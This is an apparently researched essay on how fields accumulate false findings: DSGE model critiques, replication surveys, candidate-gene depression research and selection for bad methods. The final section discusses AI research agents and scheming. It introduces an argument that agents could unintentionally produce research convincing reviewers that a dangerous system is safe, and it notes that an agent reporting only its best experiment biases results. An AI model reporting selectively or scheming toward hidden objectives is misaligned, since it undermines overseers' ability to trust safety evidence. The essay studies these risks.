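*The Trouble with Macroeconomics* (Romer, 2016) argued that the field had deteriorated for three decades, until much of it no longer qualified as scientific research. Romer objected especially to models that attribute fluctuations to shocks nobody observes directly, such as changes in technology. Suppose output falls by 3 percent in a recession, hours worked fall by 1.5 percent and capital stays the same. If labour has a weight of two-thirds in production, the fall in hours accounts for 1 percentage point of the lost output, and the economist attributes the other 2 points to worse technology. A model can then "explain" the recession by a 2 percent fall in technology. Uneasy Money's *Paul Romer on Modern Macroeconomics, Or, the “All Models Are False” Dodge* (2016) argues that this begs the question, because economists infer the shocks from the same fluctuations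 that the shocks are supposed to explain.

The objection is largely right about the stories economists tell with these models. The Smets-Wouters model has as many shocks as data series, so some sequence of shocks will reproduce almost any economic history, and finding such a sequence is no evidence for the model. Estimating the model is less circular, because the model also restricts how large the shocks usually are and how long they last, so a history that requires very unlikely shocks counts against it.

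Romer also criticised how macroeconomists treat identification, the question of whether data could determine a parameter's value even in principle. In a simple New Keynesian model, the effect of demand on inflation is approximately

c × (1 − k)² / k

where k is the share of firms that keep their prices unchanged in a given quarter, and c measures how strongly demand raises firms' costs. Suppose inflation data show that the effect is 0.05. If k is 0.75, so that firms change prices once a year on average, c must be 0.6. If k is 0.5, so that they change prices every two quarters, c must be 0.1. Both versions fit the inflation data equally well, however long the record. An economist who fixes k in advance will get a precise estimate of c, and little in the output will reveal that the precision came from an assumption.

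A strong prior has almost the same effect as a fixed value. Niepelt's summary of Romer's paper, *The Trouble with Macroeconomics*, quotes Romer's remark that "being a Bayesian means that your software never barfs", meaning that the software returns an answer even when the data contain no information about the question. According to VoxEU, priors from theory often influence the estimates more than the data do.

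Economists in the Federal Reserve System have studied this problem. *Estimating dynamic macroeconomic models* (Beltran and Draper, 2016) applied an off-the-shelf DSGE model to euro-area data from 1970 to 2009 and used simulations to find parameters that the model's structure makes hard to identify. Martínez-García, at the Dallas Fed, warned of potentially serious identification problems with less than forty years of data and recommended testing the estimation on simulated data first.

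Romer's complaint about the choice of data is harder to generalise. In 1979 the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began to raise interest rates sharply, and a deep recession and a fall in inflation followed. In *Trouble with Macroeconomics, Update*, Romer calls this the most informative episode there is about monetary policy and accuses DSGE modellers of tending to exclude it. Some do start their data later. The samples in *Bayesian Estimation of DSGE Models*, a survey by Guerron-Quintana and Nason (2025), begin in 1982, after most of the tightening. But McDonald and Shalizi fitted the Smets-Wouters model to data from 1956 onwards, which include the whole episode.

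### Blind spots and forecasts

Korinek is more concerned with what the standard methods keep economists from seeing. A model that always returns to its steady state can hardly represent an economy that destabilises itself. Economists also often judge a model by whether it reproduces the variances and correlations of ordinary times. Financial crises are too rare to affect these figures much, so a good model of crises might fail the test. Korinek thinks this is one reason the profession was unprepared for the 2008 crisis.

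His strongest argument uses Lucas's own reasoning. To reproduce swings in employment, DSGE modellers typically assume that people's willingness to work responds to wages about ten times as strongly as studies of individuals find. If the preferences in a model are not those of real people, there is no particular reason to expect them to stay the same when policy changes. The model then has the same weakness as the models Lucas criticised, even though it is internally consistent.

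Korinek also argues that such a method spreads because each economist benefits from using what colleagues already know. One method can therefore become a natural monopoly even if several would serve the field better. Researchers who all depend on one method will tend to make correlated errors, however many of them there are.

In *Thoughts on “The Trouble with Macroeconomics”* (2016), Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Minneapolis Fed, accepts Romer's criticism that many essential assumptions, such as rational expectations, rest on decades-old introspection rather than data. He rejects Romer's explanation that economists deferred too much to Lucas, Prescott and Thomas Sargent, since several research programmes flourished without support from those three. He instead blames a habit of prizing models that can give precise answers to a wide range of questions, which he calls "machines".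 He would prefer messy work on how people form expectations and how banks operate.

Forecasts can check a macroeconomic model against outside data, but in calm periods they are a poor way to tell a correct model from a wrong one. In 2010 Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak found that a standard DSGE model had forecast US inflation and growth very poorly. McDonald and Shalizi cite this result and add that simple statistical models do much better, but Edge and Gürkaynak found that statistical models and the Fed's own staff had done about as badly. They pointed out that their data came from a calm period. If a central bank offsets every disturbance it can foresee, only unforeseeable ones remain, so even a perfect model would forecast badly, as would a wrong one.

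### Two tests of the Smets-Wouters model

McDonald and Shalizi therefore asked whether economists could learn the model's parameters if the model were entirely true. They fitted it to the first 200 of their 251 quarters of US data, covering 1956 to about 2006, and used the fitted model to generate artificial economic histories. They then estimated the model again from the first 25 years of each history and forecast the next 250 years. They added five years of data at a time until they had 275 years, and repeated the whole exercise 100 times. Each estimation started from the true parameter values, which favoured the model.

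The forecast errors shrank until the estimates used about a century of data, then levelled off slightly above the errors made with the true parameters. Many parameter estimates were accurate, but others settled on wrong values or never settled. For example, the estimates of how strongly labour supply responds to wages were always too low, with an error of about 93 percent. The artificial data contained almost no information about how closely wages follow past inflation.

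Programming errors caused some of these failures. The blog himaginary (2022) quotes the economist Joshua Brault, who examined the code and found that it scaled the simulated shocks twice. A technology shock meant to have a standard deviation of 0.44 had one of 0.44², or about 0.19, in the artificial data. Brault noted that the estimated shock sizes were close to the squares of the intended values. So the procedure had correctly recovered the shocks in the data, and McDonald and Shalizi had counted this as a failure. The code also gave two unrelated parameters the same value.

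In December 2022, Shalizi added a note to *Your Favorite DSGE Sucks* saying that bugs had affected all the numerical results and that he and McDonald would rerun everything. He remained confident of the general pattern, partly because the Kydland-Prescott model had behaved similarly with off-the-shelf code. His page still had no corrected figures in July 2026, so all the numbers from both tests are provisional.

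The other test uses a form of null data. McDonald and Shalizi left the seven real series intact but swapped their labels, so that wages might be labeled as output and inflation as consumption. The labels can be assigned in 5,040 ways, only one of which is correct. A vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each series from recent values of all of them, fits equally well however the series are labeled because it treats them all alike. In a DSGE model each series has its own economic role, so wrong labels should make the fit much worse. Shalizi compares the mislabeling to confusing the hares with the lynxes in a predator-prey model.

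For each order, McDonald and Shalizi fitted the model to the first 200 quarters and compared its forecasts with the remaining 51, which run from about 2006 to 2018. They used four measures.

| Measure | What it compares | Wrong orders that beat the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Average log error ratio | Forecast errors for each series, relative to those of the right order | 38% |
| Average scaled error | Squared forecast errors, relative to each series' variance | 51% |
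| Out-of-sample likelihood | Probability that the fitted model gave to the later data | 8% |
| In-sample penalised likelihood | Fit to the first 200 quarters, with a penalty for straying from the priors | 0% |

If the labels made no difference, about half of the wrong orders would beat the right one, so the 51 percent means that correct labels gave no advantage on that measure. The right order scored 1.39, which is worse than the score of roughly 1 from always forecasting each series' average, and the best wrong order scored 0.53. On the log measure, the correct labels helped a little, but the best wrong order still had errors about 61 percent smaller than those of the right order.

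The model does better on likelihood. Out-of-sample likelihood also accounts for how uncertain each forecast was, and on this measure the right order beat 92 percent of the others. That is far better than chance, but some 400 nonsensical orders still beat it. On the data used for fitting, the right order beat all the others, though 19 percent of them came within 10 percent of its score. The right order had an advantage because economists had chosen the priors with the correct labels in mind.

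A model can fit the past best and still forecast badly if the test period is unusual, and this one included the Great Recession. With the correct labels, the model kept predicting a strong recovery that never came. With the series in a wrong order, it could forecast better just because its growth forecasts happened to be lower. The labels also mattered more for some series than for others, since hours worked, and to a lesser extent the interest rate, were often in their proper places in the orders that forecast best. McDonald and Shalizi conclude that there are strong reasons to doubt that the model captures anything important about the economy. Their figures support the narrower conclusion that the model's forecasts over this period were no evidence that it does.

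They also asked whether the model escapes the Lucas critique. Estimates of some "deep" parameters were correlated with estimates of the central bank's policy rule, in one case at 0.43. These correlations are another symptom of weak identification. They can't show that people's preferences change with policy, because the true parameters never changed in these simulations.

The replies dealt mostly with the simulations. Marginal Revolution's *A Big and Embarrassing Challenge to DSGE Models* (2022) found the results damning, but corrected McDonald and Shalizi's suggestion that nobody had run such simulations before. Users of Dynare, the standard software for DSGE models, discussed the paper in a forum thread with the same title, *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective*. One remembered that estimation on simulated data usually works well, and another cited a 2012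 paper in which it had. A third replied that economists already know they shouldn't estimate certain parameters, so they fix the values beforehand. That is sensible practice, but the values then come from the economist, as Romer argued.

None of these replies explains why models forecast so well with swapped labels. The idea behind the test is useful outside economics, and researchers have since tested AI agents similarly by editing the evidence they receive.

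### The defence from microeconomic evidence

*On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018), the fullest defence of these models, begins by conceding that aggregate data are compatible with many models that give different answers to policy questions. But DSGE models contain households and firms, so economists can use evidence about real households and firms to rule models out. In the sticky-price example, a record of how often shops change their prices would be an outside check on the model. If shops change them every two quarters, then k is 0.5 and c must be 0.1.

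The decline of real business cycle models is the best example of such evidence changing economists' minds. According to Christiano and colleagues, studies of individuals contradicted the assumption that credit, insurance and labour markets work perfectly. The models also failed to reproduce the size of fluctuations in hours worked, and had no role for money in episodes where most historians think it mattered. Most economists moved on to New Keynesian models, even though the real business cycle models were internally consistent.

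Christiano and colleagues also describe using an estimate that didn't come from a DSGE model. They used vector autoregressions to measure what happens after an unexpected cut in interest rates. Output, consumption and investment rise slowly and then fall back, in a hump shape. The basic pattern held when they repeated the analysis with 700 combinations of starting date and number of lags. To reproduce the hump, they had earlier assumed that people's enjoyment of consumption depends on what they are used to, and that changing investment quickly is costly.

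Korinek mentions strong consumption habits as an example of bending a model to fit the data. Christiano and colleagues cite support for habits from finance and psychology, which counts in the model's favour. The model's match with the hump is weak evidence, because they chose the assumptions to produce it. They also admit that their usual model of sticky prices, in which firms may change a price only at random moments, conflicts with some evidence about individual firms. They keep it because it is convenient and, in their view, a good approximation when inflation is moderate. Microeconomic evidence can therefore rule out an assumption only if economists are willing to drop that assumption.

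Finally, they point out that central banks around the world use DSGE models, and say the models are meeting the "market test". This is weaker evidence than the rest, since the natural monopoly Korinek describes would also lead to widespread use.

### The financial crisis and the inflation of 2021 to 2023

DSGE models did not predict the 2008 financial crisis. Christiano and colleagues accept this and explain why economists had paid so little attention to financial frictions, meaning obstacles to borrowing and lending, when building the models. Postwar recessions in the United States and western Europe had seldom seemed to start in the financial system, and adding financial frictions to the models had hardly changed the results. Leaving them out was therefore reasonable given the data, but the data included no crisis like the one in 2008.

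Modellers then changed the models considerably. Mark Gertler and Nobuhiro Kiyotaki built one in which a modest loss can cause a bank run. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which banks outside the regulated system have assets worth 120 and debts of 100. Even in a panic, a forced sale would bring in enough to repay the debts, so lenders have no reason to run. If the assets fall in value to 110, the banks are still solvent in normal times, but a forced sale would bring in only 95, so each lender has a reason to withdraw if others do.

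The inferred shocks can also depend heavily on the choice of data. One group of economists had attributed about 50 percent of the variation in US output over the business cycle to shocks in the technology for producing capital goods. When Christiano and two co-authors added financial data, including the value of the stock market, they attributed 13 percent to these shocks and 60 percent to changes in how risky individual firms are. Shocks to the supply of capital would make the stock market rise in recessions, but it actually falls. This supports Romer's complaint that the shocks were partly an artefact of the method, but it also shows economists correcting a conclusion with new evidence.

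Modellers also replaced the single representative household with many that differ, because studies of individuals had found that many households can't borrow as much as they would like. In one of these models, a cut in interest rates works mostly by raising incomes, which households then spend. Kocherlakota had warned younger economists that richer data would not be enough, since the modeller still has to decide how households differ and what they expect, and can make those choices without evidence.

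The revised models forecast reasonably well for a time. Christiano and colleagues cite a comparison of real-time forecasts in which the New York Fed's DSGE model was about as accurate as private forecasters. It also predicted the slow recovery after 2008 better than the Fed's policymakers did. The modelers could not have tuned these forecasts to the outcome, which makes the results better evidence than any fit to past data.

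The inflation that began in 2021 was a harder test. Economists at the New York Fed found that their model's forecasts had been somewhat less accurate than those of private forecasters since the pandemic, though the inflation surprised almost everyone. In December 2020 the median Fed policymaker expected inflation of 1.8 percent in 2021, but actual inflation exceeded 5 percent. In hindsight, economists can use a DSGE model to attribute the rise to a large shock to firms' profit margins, the kind of explanation Romer objected to.

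The pandemic also produced data unlike any modellers had seen before. *The St. Louis Fed DSGE Model* (2024) accounts specially for the pandemic in its estimation. Guerron-Quintana and Nason estimated one model on four samples, ending in 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2022, to show how the estimates change as new data are added.

### A forecasting network trained on simulations

A coherent model may be useful even if economists doubt that it is true. In *Learning the Macroeconomic Language*, first released in December 2025, Chib, Tan and Zhang (2026) used a version of the Smets-Wouters DSGE model to generate training data for a small neural network. They estimated the model on only 50 quarters of data, from 1947 to 1959, and simulated 10 million quarters from it. They then trained the network on a mix of 90 percent simulated data and 10 percent real data from 1960 to 2017. They tested it on 31 held-out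 quarters, from late 2017 to mid-2025, which include the pandemic and the surge in inflation.

The network had to predict which of ten ranges each variable would fall into in the next quarter. It was right about the interest rate in 22 quarters, compared with 15 for a vector autoregression. Both were right about inflation in only six. The network was less overconfident, though, and typically gave the actual inflation range a probability of 13 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the vector autoregression and 10 percent for blind guessing. When Chib and colleagues reversed the mixture, so that 90 percent was real data, the network's probability for the actual inflation range fell to 11 percent and most other forecasts also got worse. But forecasts of hours worked gave the actual range a higher probability, perhaps because the DSGE model describes hours badly.

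These results suggest that a theory can compensate for scarce data, provided that researchers use a held-out test to set its weight. They provide less evidence about whether the theory is right. The simulations may have helped because they contain sound economics, or because any large supply of plausible data would have kept the network from memorising 231 real quarters. Training the same network on simulations with swapped labels would help separate these explanations. The differences in accuracy are also small for most variables. For output growth, the network was right in four quarters and the vector autoregression in two.

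### Where the analogy with automated research fails

The DSGE debate is an imperfect precedent for automated research, mainly because economists did fit these models to data. The estimates would have been different if the economy had behaved differently, and real business cycle models lost most of their support when evidence went against them. But the data left too many parameters and shocks undetermined, and economists filled the gaps with shared assumptions. AI agents that mostly read and review one another's papers could have much less contact with evidence than these economists had, though agents that run many real experiments could have more.

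DSGE models also had prominent critics from the start. Romer, Korinek and Kocherlakota all belong to the profession they criticised, and the models' defenders answered such critics in public. When McDonald and Shalizi made mistakes of their own, an outsider found them within weeks because the code was available. If the critics in an automated pipeline are copies of the model that wrote the papers, they are likely to miss the same problems. Even the human critics had limited success, but the financial crisis, by Christiano and colleagues' account, had an enormous impact on the models.

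Finally, policymakers used DSGE models alongside other tools. Korinek wrote in 2015 that no major central bank used one as its main model. Federal Reserve staff used several models to examine what might happen if, for example, the oil price fell, and the policymakers who read the results also had historical evidence and their own judgement. People with other sources of information could therefore catch an error in a DSGE model before it affected interest rates. In an automated pipeline, the next agent may use the result immediately.

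## Replication crises and fields built on false findings

Psychologists and biologists can repeat their experiments, which macroeconomists rarely can. They also collect their own data, and other scientists review their papers before publication. Even so, several large projects since 2011 have repeated published experiments and often failed to reproduce the results. The projects' figures are the best available evidence of how many unreliable findings can accumulate in fields that regularly collect data.

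### Ioannidis's formula

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated what share of a field's positive findings are true. A finding is positive if it is statistically significant, which usually means that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no effect. The share depends on four quantities:

- R, the prior odds: the number of true hypotheses that the field tests, divided by the number of false ones.
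- 1 − β, the power: the probability that a study detects an effect that exists.
- α, the threshold: the probability that a study finds an effect by chance when none exists.
- u, the bias: the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example because they changed the analysis until it worked.

The share of positive findings that are true is then

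(1 − β + uβ)R / [(1 − β + uβ)R + α + u(1 − α)]

Suppose a field tests 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, so R is 0.1. Power is 0.8 and the significance threshold is 0.05. Without bias, researchers get 80 true positives and 50 false positives, so 62 percent of their positive findings are true. If the bias, u, is 0.3, they also report 30 percent of the negative results as positive. This adds 6 true findings and 285 false ones, and the share of positive findings that are true falls to 20 percent.

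Bigger studies can't fully fix this. Ioannidis (2007) pointed out in a reply to critics that even if β and α both fall to zero, the share can't exceed R / (R + u), which is 25 percent in this example. More data would not have corrected the battery study either.

Competition between teams also lowers the share of positive findings that are true. If ten unbiased teams test each of the 1,100 hypotheses, about 400 of the false ones will get at least one positive result by chance. If readers hear only of the positive results, about 20 percent of the hypotheses that seem confirmed will again be true. Publishing all ten results would solve the problem, because a true hypothesis would typically get eight positive results and a false one would get none or one. A research agent that runs ten experiments and reports only the best one creates the same problem on its own.

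In a comment on Ioannidis's paper, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect, but they found the proof partly circular because the model lets no study provide more than modest evidence. Ioannidis answered that his equations work with any threshold, and that findings from most kinds of study would probably have less than a 50 percent chance of being true even without bias. The formula is arithmetic, but the claim in the title that "most" findings are false depends on values of R and u that Ioannidis had to assume, so researchers had to repeat published studies to find out how reliable they were.

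### Fields with no true effects

Ioannidis also considered a field with no true relationships to find (R = 0). In his example, no food affects the risk of a certain tumour, but researchers have studied 60 nutrients and linked every one to it. They report that the third of people who eat the most of a nutrient get the tumour 1.2 to 1.4 times as often as the third who eat the least. The true ratio is 1, so these numbers measure only the field's bias, and among such fields the one that reports the strongest effects is the most biased.

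The papers in a field built on false findings could be highly coherent, because the same habits of analysis would bias every study in the same direction. Running the field's usual analyses on data with no real effect could expose this shared bias, and researchers have since tried this with AI agents.

### Large replication surveys

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies that three psychology journals published in 2008. Its 270 members used the original materials where they could, and usually tested enough people to detect effects of the reported size. If all 97 of the original positive findings had been true and accurately measured, about 89 should have come out positive again, but only 35 did. The average effect was half as large as in the original studies.

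Findings with stronger original evidence were more likely to replicate. Of those with a p-value below 0.001, 63 percent replicated, compared with 18 percent of those above 0.04. Half of the findings in cognitive psychology replicated, but only a quarter of those in social psychology did.

Colin Camerer and colleagues found higher replication rates in two smaller projects. They repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics in 2016 and 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018, and about six in ten replications succeeded each time.

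The largest survey so far is part of SCORE, a programme funded by the US military research agency DARPA to improve how people judge the credibility of research. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. They replicated 49 percent of the papers. The typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

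For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026), the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative recruited 56 laboratories to repeat experiments that used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measure of gene activity and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. An independent committee judged the replications of 45 experiments valid. The typical difference between treated and untreated groups was 80 percent in the original papers and 8 percent in the replications.

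| Survey | Findings tested | Significant in the original direction | Range across all criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration, psychology | 97 | 36% | 36–68% |
| Camerer and colleagues, economics | 18 | 61% | 61–78% |
| Camerer and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 57–67% |
| Tyner and colleagues, social sciences | 164 papers | 49% | 29–75% |
| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, biology | 45 | 20% | 20–44% |

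The ranges are wide because the criteria measure different things. In Tyner and colleagues' survey, the lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect falls within the replication's margin of error. The highest comes from pooling the old and new data and checking whether the combined effect is significant. Pooling counts the original study as evidence for its own finding, so the highest rate is also the least informative.

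SCORE also compared replication with checks that reuse the original data. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that researchers reran the original analysis for 143 papers and got at least approximately the same result for 74 percent. For another 100 papers, at least five analysts each chose their own way to answer the original question with the same data, and 74 percent of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion. But measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another across the programme. A successful rerun is therefore weak evidence about whether new data would support the claim.

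In the SCORE project, people who read the papers could predict which claims would replicate, with success rates of 76 and 78 percent for the best measures. Three automated methods could not do so consistently. The project began in 2019, so this result is a poor guide to what current AI models can do.

### Whether the replications were at fault

A replication can fail even if the original finding was true, because the new study may have been too small or badly run, or conditions may have changed in a way that matters. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues raised this objection against the Open Science Collaboration in 2016. They noted that replications succeeded about 60 percent of the time when the original authors had endorsed the plan, and about 15 percent when they had not. The difference could be due to bad plans, or to authors who already doubted their findings and were reluctant to endorse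 any plan.

Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested these explanations in a 2020 study. They took ten of the replications whose designs the original authors had criticised in advance, had experts review and improve the designs, and ran both versions in several laboratories. The improved designs made almost no difference. The typical correlation was 0.05 with the improved designs and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

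In 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues tested whether psychological findings depend on local conditions by repeating 28 of them with people from 36 countries. About half replicated. Most of the others were weak or absent nearly everywhere, whereas findings that depended on local conditions should have appeared in some places and not in others.

The Brazilian project allowed a similar comparison. If ordinary differences between laboratories explained the failures, the replications should have differed from one another as much as from the original. They were closer to one another, clearly for the maze experiments but not clearly for the cell survival test. Selecting original results for statistical significance would produce this pattern.

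The objection explains some failures. In Tyner and colleagues' survey, 10 percent of papers produced a significant result in the opposite direction, compared with the 2 or 3 percent expected by chance if there were no effects. Conditions or hidden differences between the groups probably mattered in some of these cases. Measurements also varied much more in the Brazilian replications than in the original experiments, which made real effects harder to detect. But among the 35 experiments that still had enough power, only 26 percent reached significance in the original direction.

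Low power is harder to rule out as a cause of psychology's failed replications than the Open Science Collaboration's figures suggest. Its replications had 92 percent power on average, assuming that the original studies had measured the effects correctly. If every effect were real but half as large as reported, a replication planned for 92 percent power would succeed only about 39 percent of the time, which is close to the 36 percent observed. But many of the failures would then have fallen just short of statistical significance. Their p-values were instead spread almost evenly, as they would be if most of these effects were close to zero. The most likely explanation is a mixture of false findings and exaggerated ones, so the failure rate overstates the share that were entirely false.

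### Candidate genes for depression

A false finding wastes more effort when other researchers build on it. Depression tends to run in families, and in the 1990s researchers began to look for the genes responsible. Reading a person's whole genome was too expensive, so they studied candidate genes, whose known function suggested a role in the illness. The gene for the serotonin transporter was an obvious choice because many antidepressants block this protein. 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA near the gene, has a short and a long variant. Early studies gave conflicting results on whether people with the short variant were more often depressed.

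Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of Life Stress on Depression*, offered a reason for the disagreement. They had followed a group of young New Zealanders and found that stressful events led to depression more often in those with the short variant. If the gene mattered only under stress, studies that ignored stress could easily have missed its effect. By July 2018 other publications had cited the paper more than 8,000 times.

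A biological explanation was already available. *Depression research*, a 2010 review, reports that the short variant makes the gene less active, so cells produce less of the transporter and take up less serotonin. Brain scans and experiments on mice and monkeys seemed to fit this explanation. By 2013 a literature search on depression and genetic association returned more than 1,500 papers, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes, but few of the groups agreed with one another.

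Researchers often responded to conflicting results by adding conditions. *5-HTTLPR and use of antidepressants after colorectal cancer* (2015) suggests that the interaction might exist only at certain stages of life, for certain kinds of stress, in one sex or for some forms of depression. Any of these could be true, but each gives researchers another way to explain a negative result and another chance of a false positive. A study that looks separately at two sexes, three kinds of stress and two measures of depression makes 12 comparisons. If no effect exists and the comparisons are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level.

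*Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* reviewed 315 papers on gene-environment interactions, including some on depression, and found that between 67 and 83 percent reported a significant interaction. This made the literature look convincing, but 219 of the papers used samples that also appeared in other papers, so there were fewer independent tests than papers.

Meta-analyses of these studies disagreed. Two early ones, of 5 and 14 studies, found no interaction, according to *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences*. Later, larger ones did find one. A 2014 meta-analysis combined 81 studies and put the probability of such results arising by chance at about one in a million. That calculation assumes researchers publish their results whatever they find. A review of studies from 2000 to 2009 had found that 96 percent of new interactions between candidate genes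 and environment were significant, compared with 27 percent of attempts to replicate them. The typical study had 345 participants.

Culverhouse, Bowes and an international group of colleagues tried a better method than pooling published results. They published their plan first, in *Protocol for a collaborative meta-analysis of 5-HTTLPR, stress, and depression* (2013), and the teams then analysed their original data in an agreed way, covering 38,802 people in total. The results appeared in 2018. *The serotonin theory of depression* (2022) gives the main estimate as an odds ratio of 1.05, where 1 means no interaction, with a 95 percent interval from 0.91 to 1.21. Another 2018 meta-analysis, which pooled published results, reported an odds ratio of 1.18 as significant.

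In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often in connection with depression. They preregistered their analysis, publishing the plan before carrying it out. Their samples ranged from 62,138 to 443,264 people. They tried several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity, and used a lenient significance threshold to avoid missing an effect.

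They found no clear evidence that any of the well-known variants affected depression, alone or in combination with stress. One variant, in a different gene, passed the significance threshold with a tiny effect, which is unsurprising after so many tests. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 65 percent in the same data, so the measurements were good enough to detect a real cause.

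Supporters of the candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Border and colleagues tested this objection by simulation. They found that even if a coin toss had determined half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports, their samples would almost certainly have revealed any effect large enough for a typical small study to detect.

The result also justifies a low value of R, because the 18 candidate genes did no better than genes chosen at random. Researchers had thought that biological knowledge gave these genes much better odds than those in Ioannidis's 2005 example. He imagined a search through 100,000 genetic variants, ten of which affect schizophrenia. With 60 percent power, only about one in 800 significant results would be true.

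These researchers had real data, and any single study could have come out negative, as many did. The literature was less well grounded because authors and journals favoured positive results, and researchers could explain away negative ones by adding conditions. The hypothesis also persisted after the large tests. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) pooled 22 studies and concluded that the short variant matters under chronic stress but not acute stress. In August 2026, *Integrating NRG1 and OXT Polymorphisms, Maternal Psychological Vulnerability, and Obstetric–Neonatal Outcomes*, a pilot study of two other genes, cited the criticisms of candidate-gene research but still used that design.

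### How poor methods spread

Statisticians had warned against small samples and flexible analysis for decades. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a simulation to explain why such warnings have so little effect. The model contains 100 laboratories, and one in ten of the hypotheses they test is true. Each laboratory has an effort level between 1 and 100, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer experiments. Laboratories earn credit by publishing, and they can publish a new result only if it is positive. From time to time, an old laboratory closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory, which inherits its founder's methods with small random changes.

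The table shows the results of the model's formulas for a careful and a careless laboratory over 1,000 rounds. Both have a power of 0.8, but the false positive rate is 5 percent for the careful laboratory and 67 percent for the careless one.

| Effort | Experiments | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

The careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers, so more new laboratories copy its methods. In the simulations, effort fell towards its minimum and most published findings became false. Nobody in the model cheats or even tries to publish more. The process requires only that methods vary, successful laboratories pass theirs on, and success depends on the number of papers, so it would also apply to developers who keep whichever research agents get the most papers accepted.

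Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's work, and heavily penalized a laboratory when its published result failed to replicate. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* describes how other researchers independently rebuilt the model years later. The original code turned out to contain an error that kept each laboratory's replication rate at its starting value. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction to their paper and reported that their conclusions still held.

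The model is exaggerated in some ways. A real laboratory with a false positive rate of 67 percent would probably get a bad reputation, and reviewers can often recognise careless work. But some evidence supports the mechanism. Smaldino and McElreath reviewed surveys of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences and found that power to detect small effects averaged only 24 percent and had not improved over several decades. In the Brazilian project, experiments replicated less well if the senior author had published more papers in the preceding five years. This correlation was weak and could be due to chance, because the project tested many possible predictors.

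### What exposed the errors, and how long it took

The first warning about candidate genes came before the New Zealand study, in a 2002 survey of reported links between genes and common diseases. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites the survey's finding that, of 166 links studied at least three times, only six had replicated consistently. Anyone who knew this figure had reason to doubt a new link, however plausible its mechanism. But the test by Border and colleagues came 16 years after the paper by Caspi and colleagues.

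Much of the delay was practical. The largest known effect of a single common variant on depression is so small that a study would need about 34,000 people to have a good chance of detecting it, more than any laboratory could recruit alone. Border and colleagues relied on UK Biobank, which enrolled about 500,000 volunteers between 2006 and 2010, and on an international consortium. The analysis took little time by comparison, and although AI could speed up such work, someone would still have to collect the blood samples.

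Replication surveys were also slow. The Open Science Collaboration published its results seven years after the papers it tested, and the papers SCORE tested were 8 to 17 years old when its results appeared. In the meantime, other scientists could cite these papers and build on them.

The surveys relied on people who had no stake in the original result. The Brazilian project also gave each laboratory a description of the methods without naming the original paper or revealing its findings. Independence of this kind seems to matter more than skill, since in the psychology survey the replication team's expertise was only weakly related to whether a finding replicated.

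Preregistration was the other common element. Before they see the data, researchers deposit a dated plan that states their hypothesis, sample size and analysis. They can still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell which results they had predicted. In Ioannidis's terms, preregistration lowers u. In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44 percent of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 percent of ordinary papers. Some of this gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses.

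Clinical trials show a similar change. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by one US institute and found that 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit before 2000. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 of 25 did. Many of the later trials reported benefits on other outcomes, and under the old rules researchers could have presented one of those as the main result. Treatments may also have become harder to improve on.

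A registered plan helps only if researchers follow it and readers compare it with the paper. In the Brazilian project, researchers departed from their plans in some way in 95 percent of replications, mostly for practical reasons. The project recorded every departure, which made it possible to judge how much the departures mattered. Preregistration also does nothing about errors in the plan itself, so two laboratories that register the same faulty questionnaire can confirm each other's results indefinitely.

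## Why automated alignment research may hide its errors

Psychologists and geneticists took years to discover how many of their findings were false, and the delay mostly wasted time and money. A similar delay in alignment research could do far more harm. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that AI agents could produce a body of research that convinces careful reviewers that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent intends to mislead anyone.

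### An estimate that depends on judgement

The argument starts from a plan that several alignment researchers have proposed in some form. Developers first confirm that their research agents aren't scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help study a somewhat more capable successor. If the successor seems safe, it joins the agents in studying the next system, and so on until the systems are far more capable than people. At each step, researchers combine their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming.

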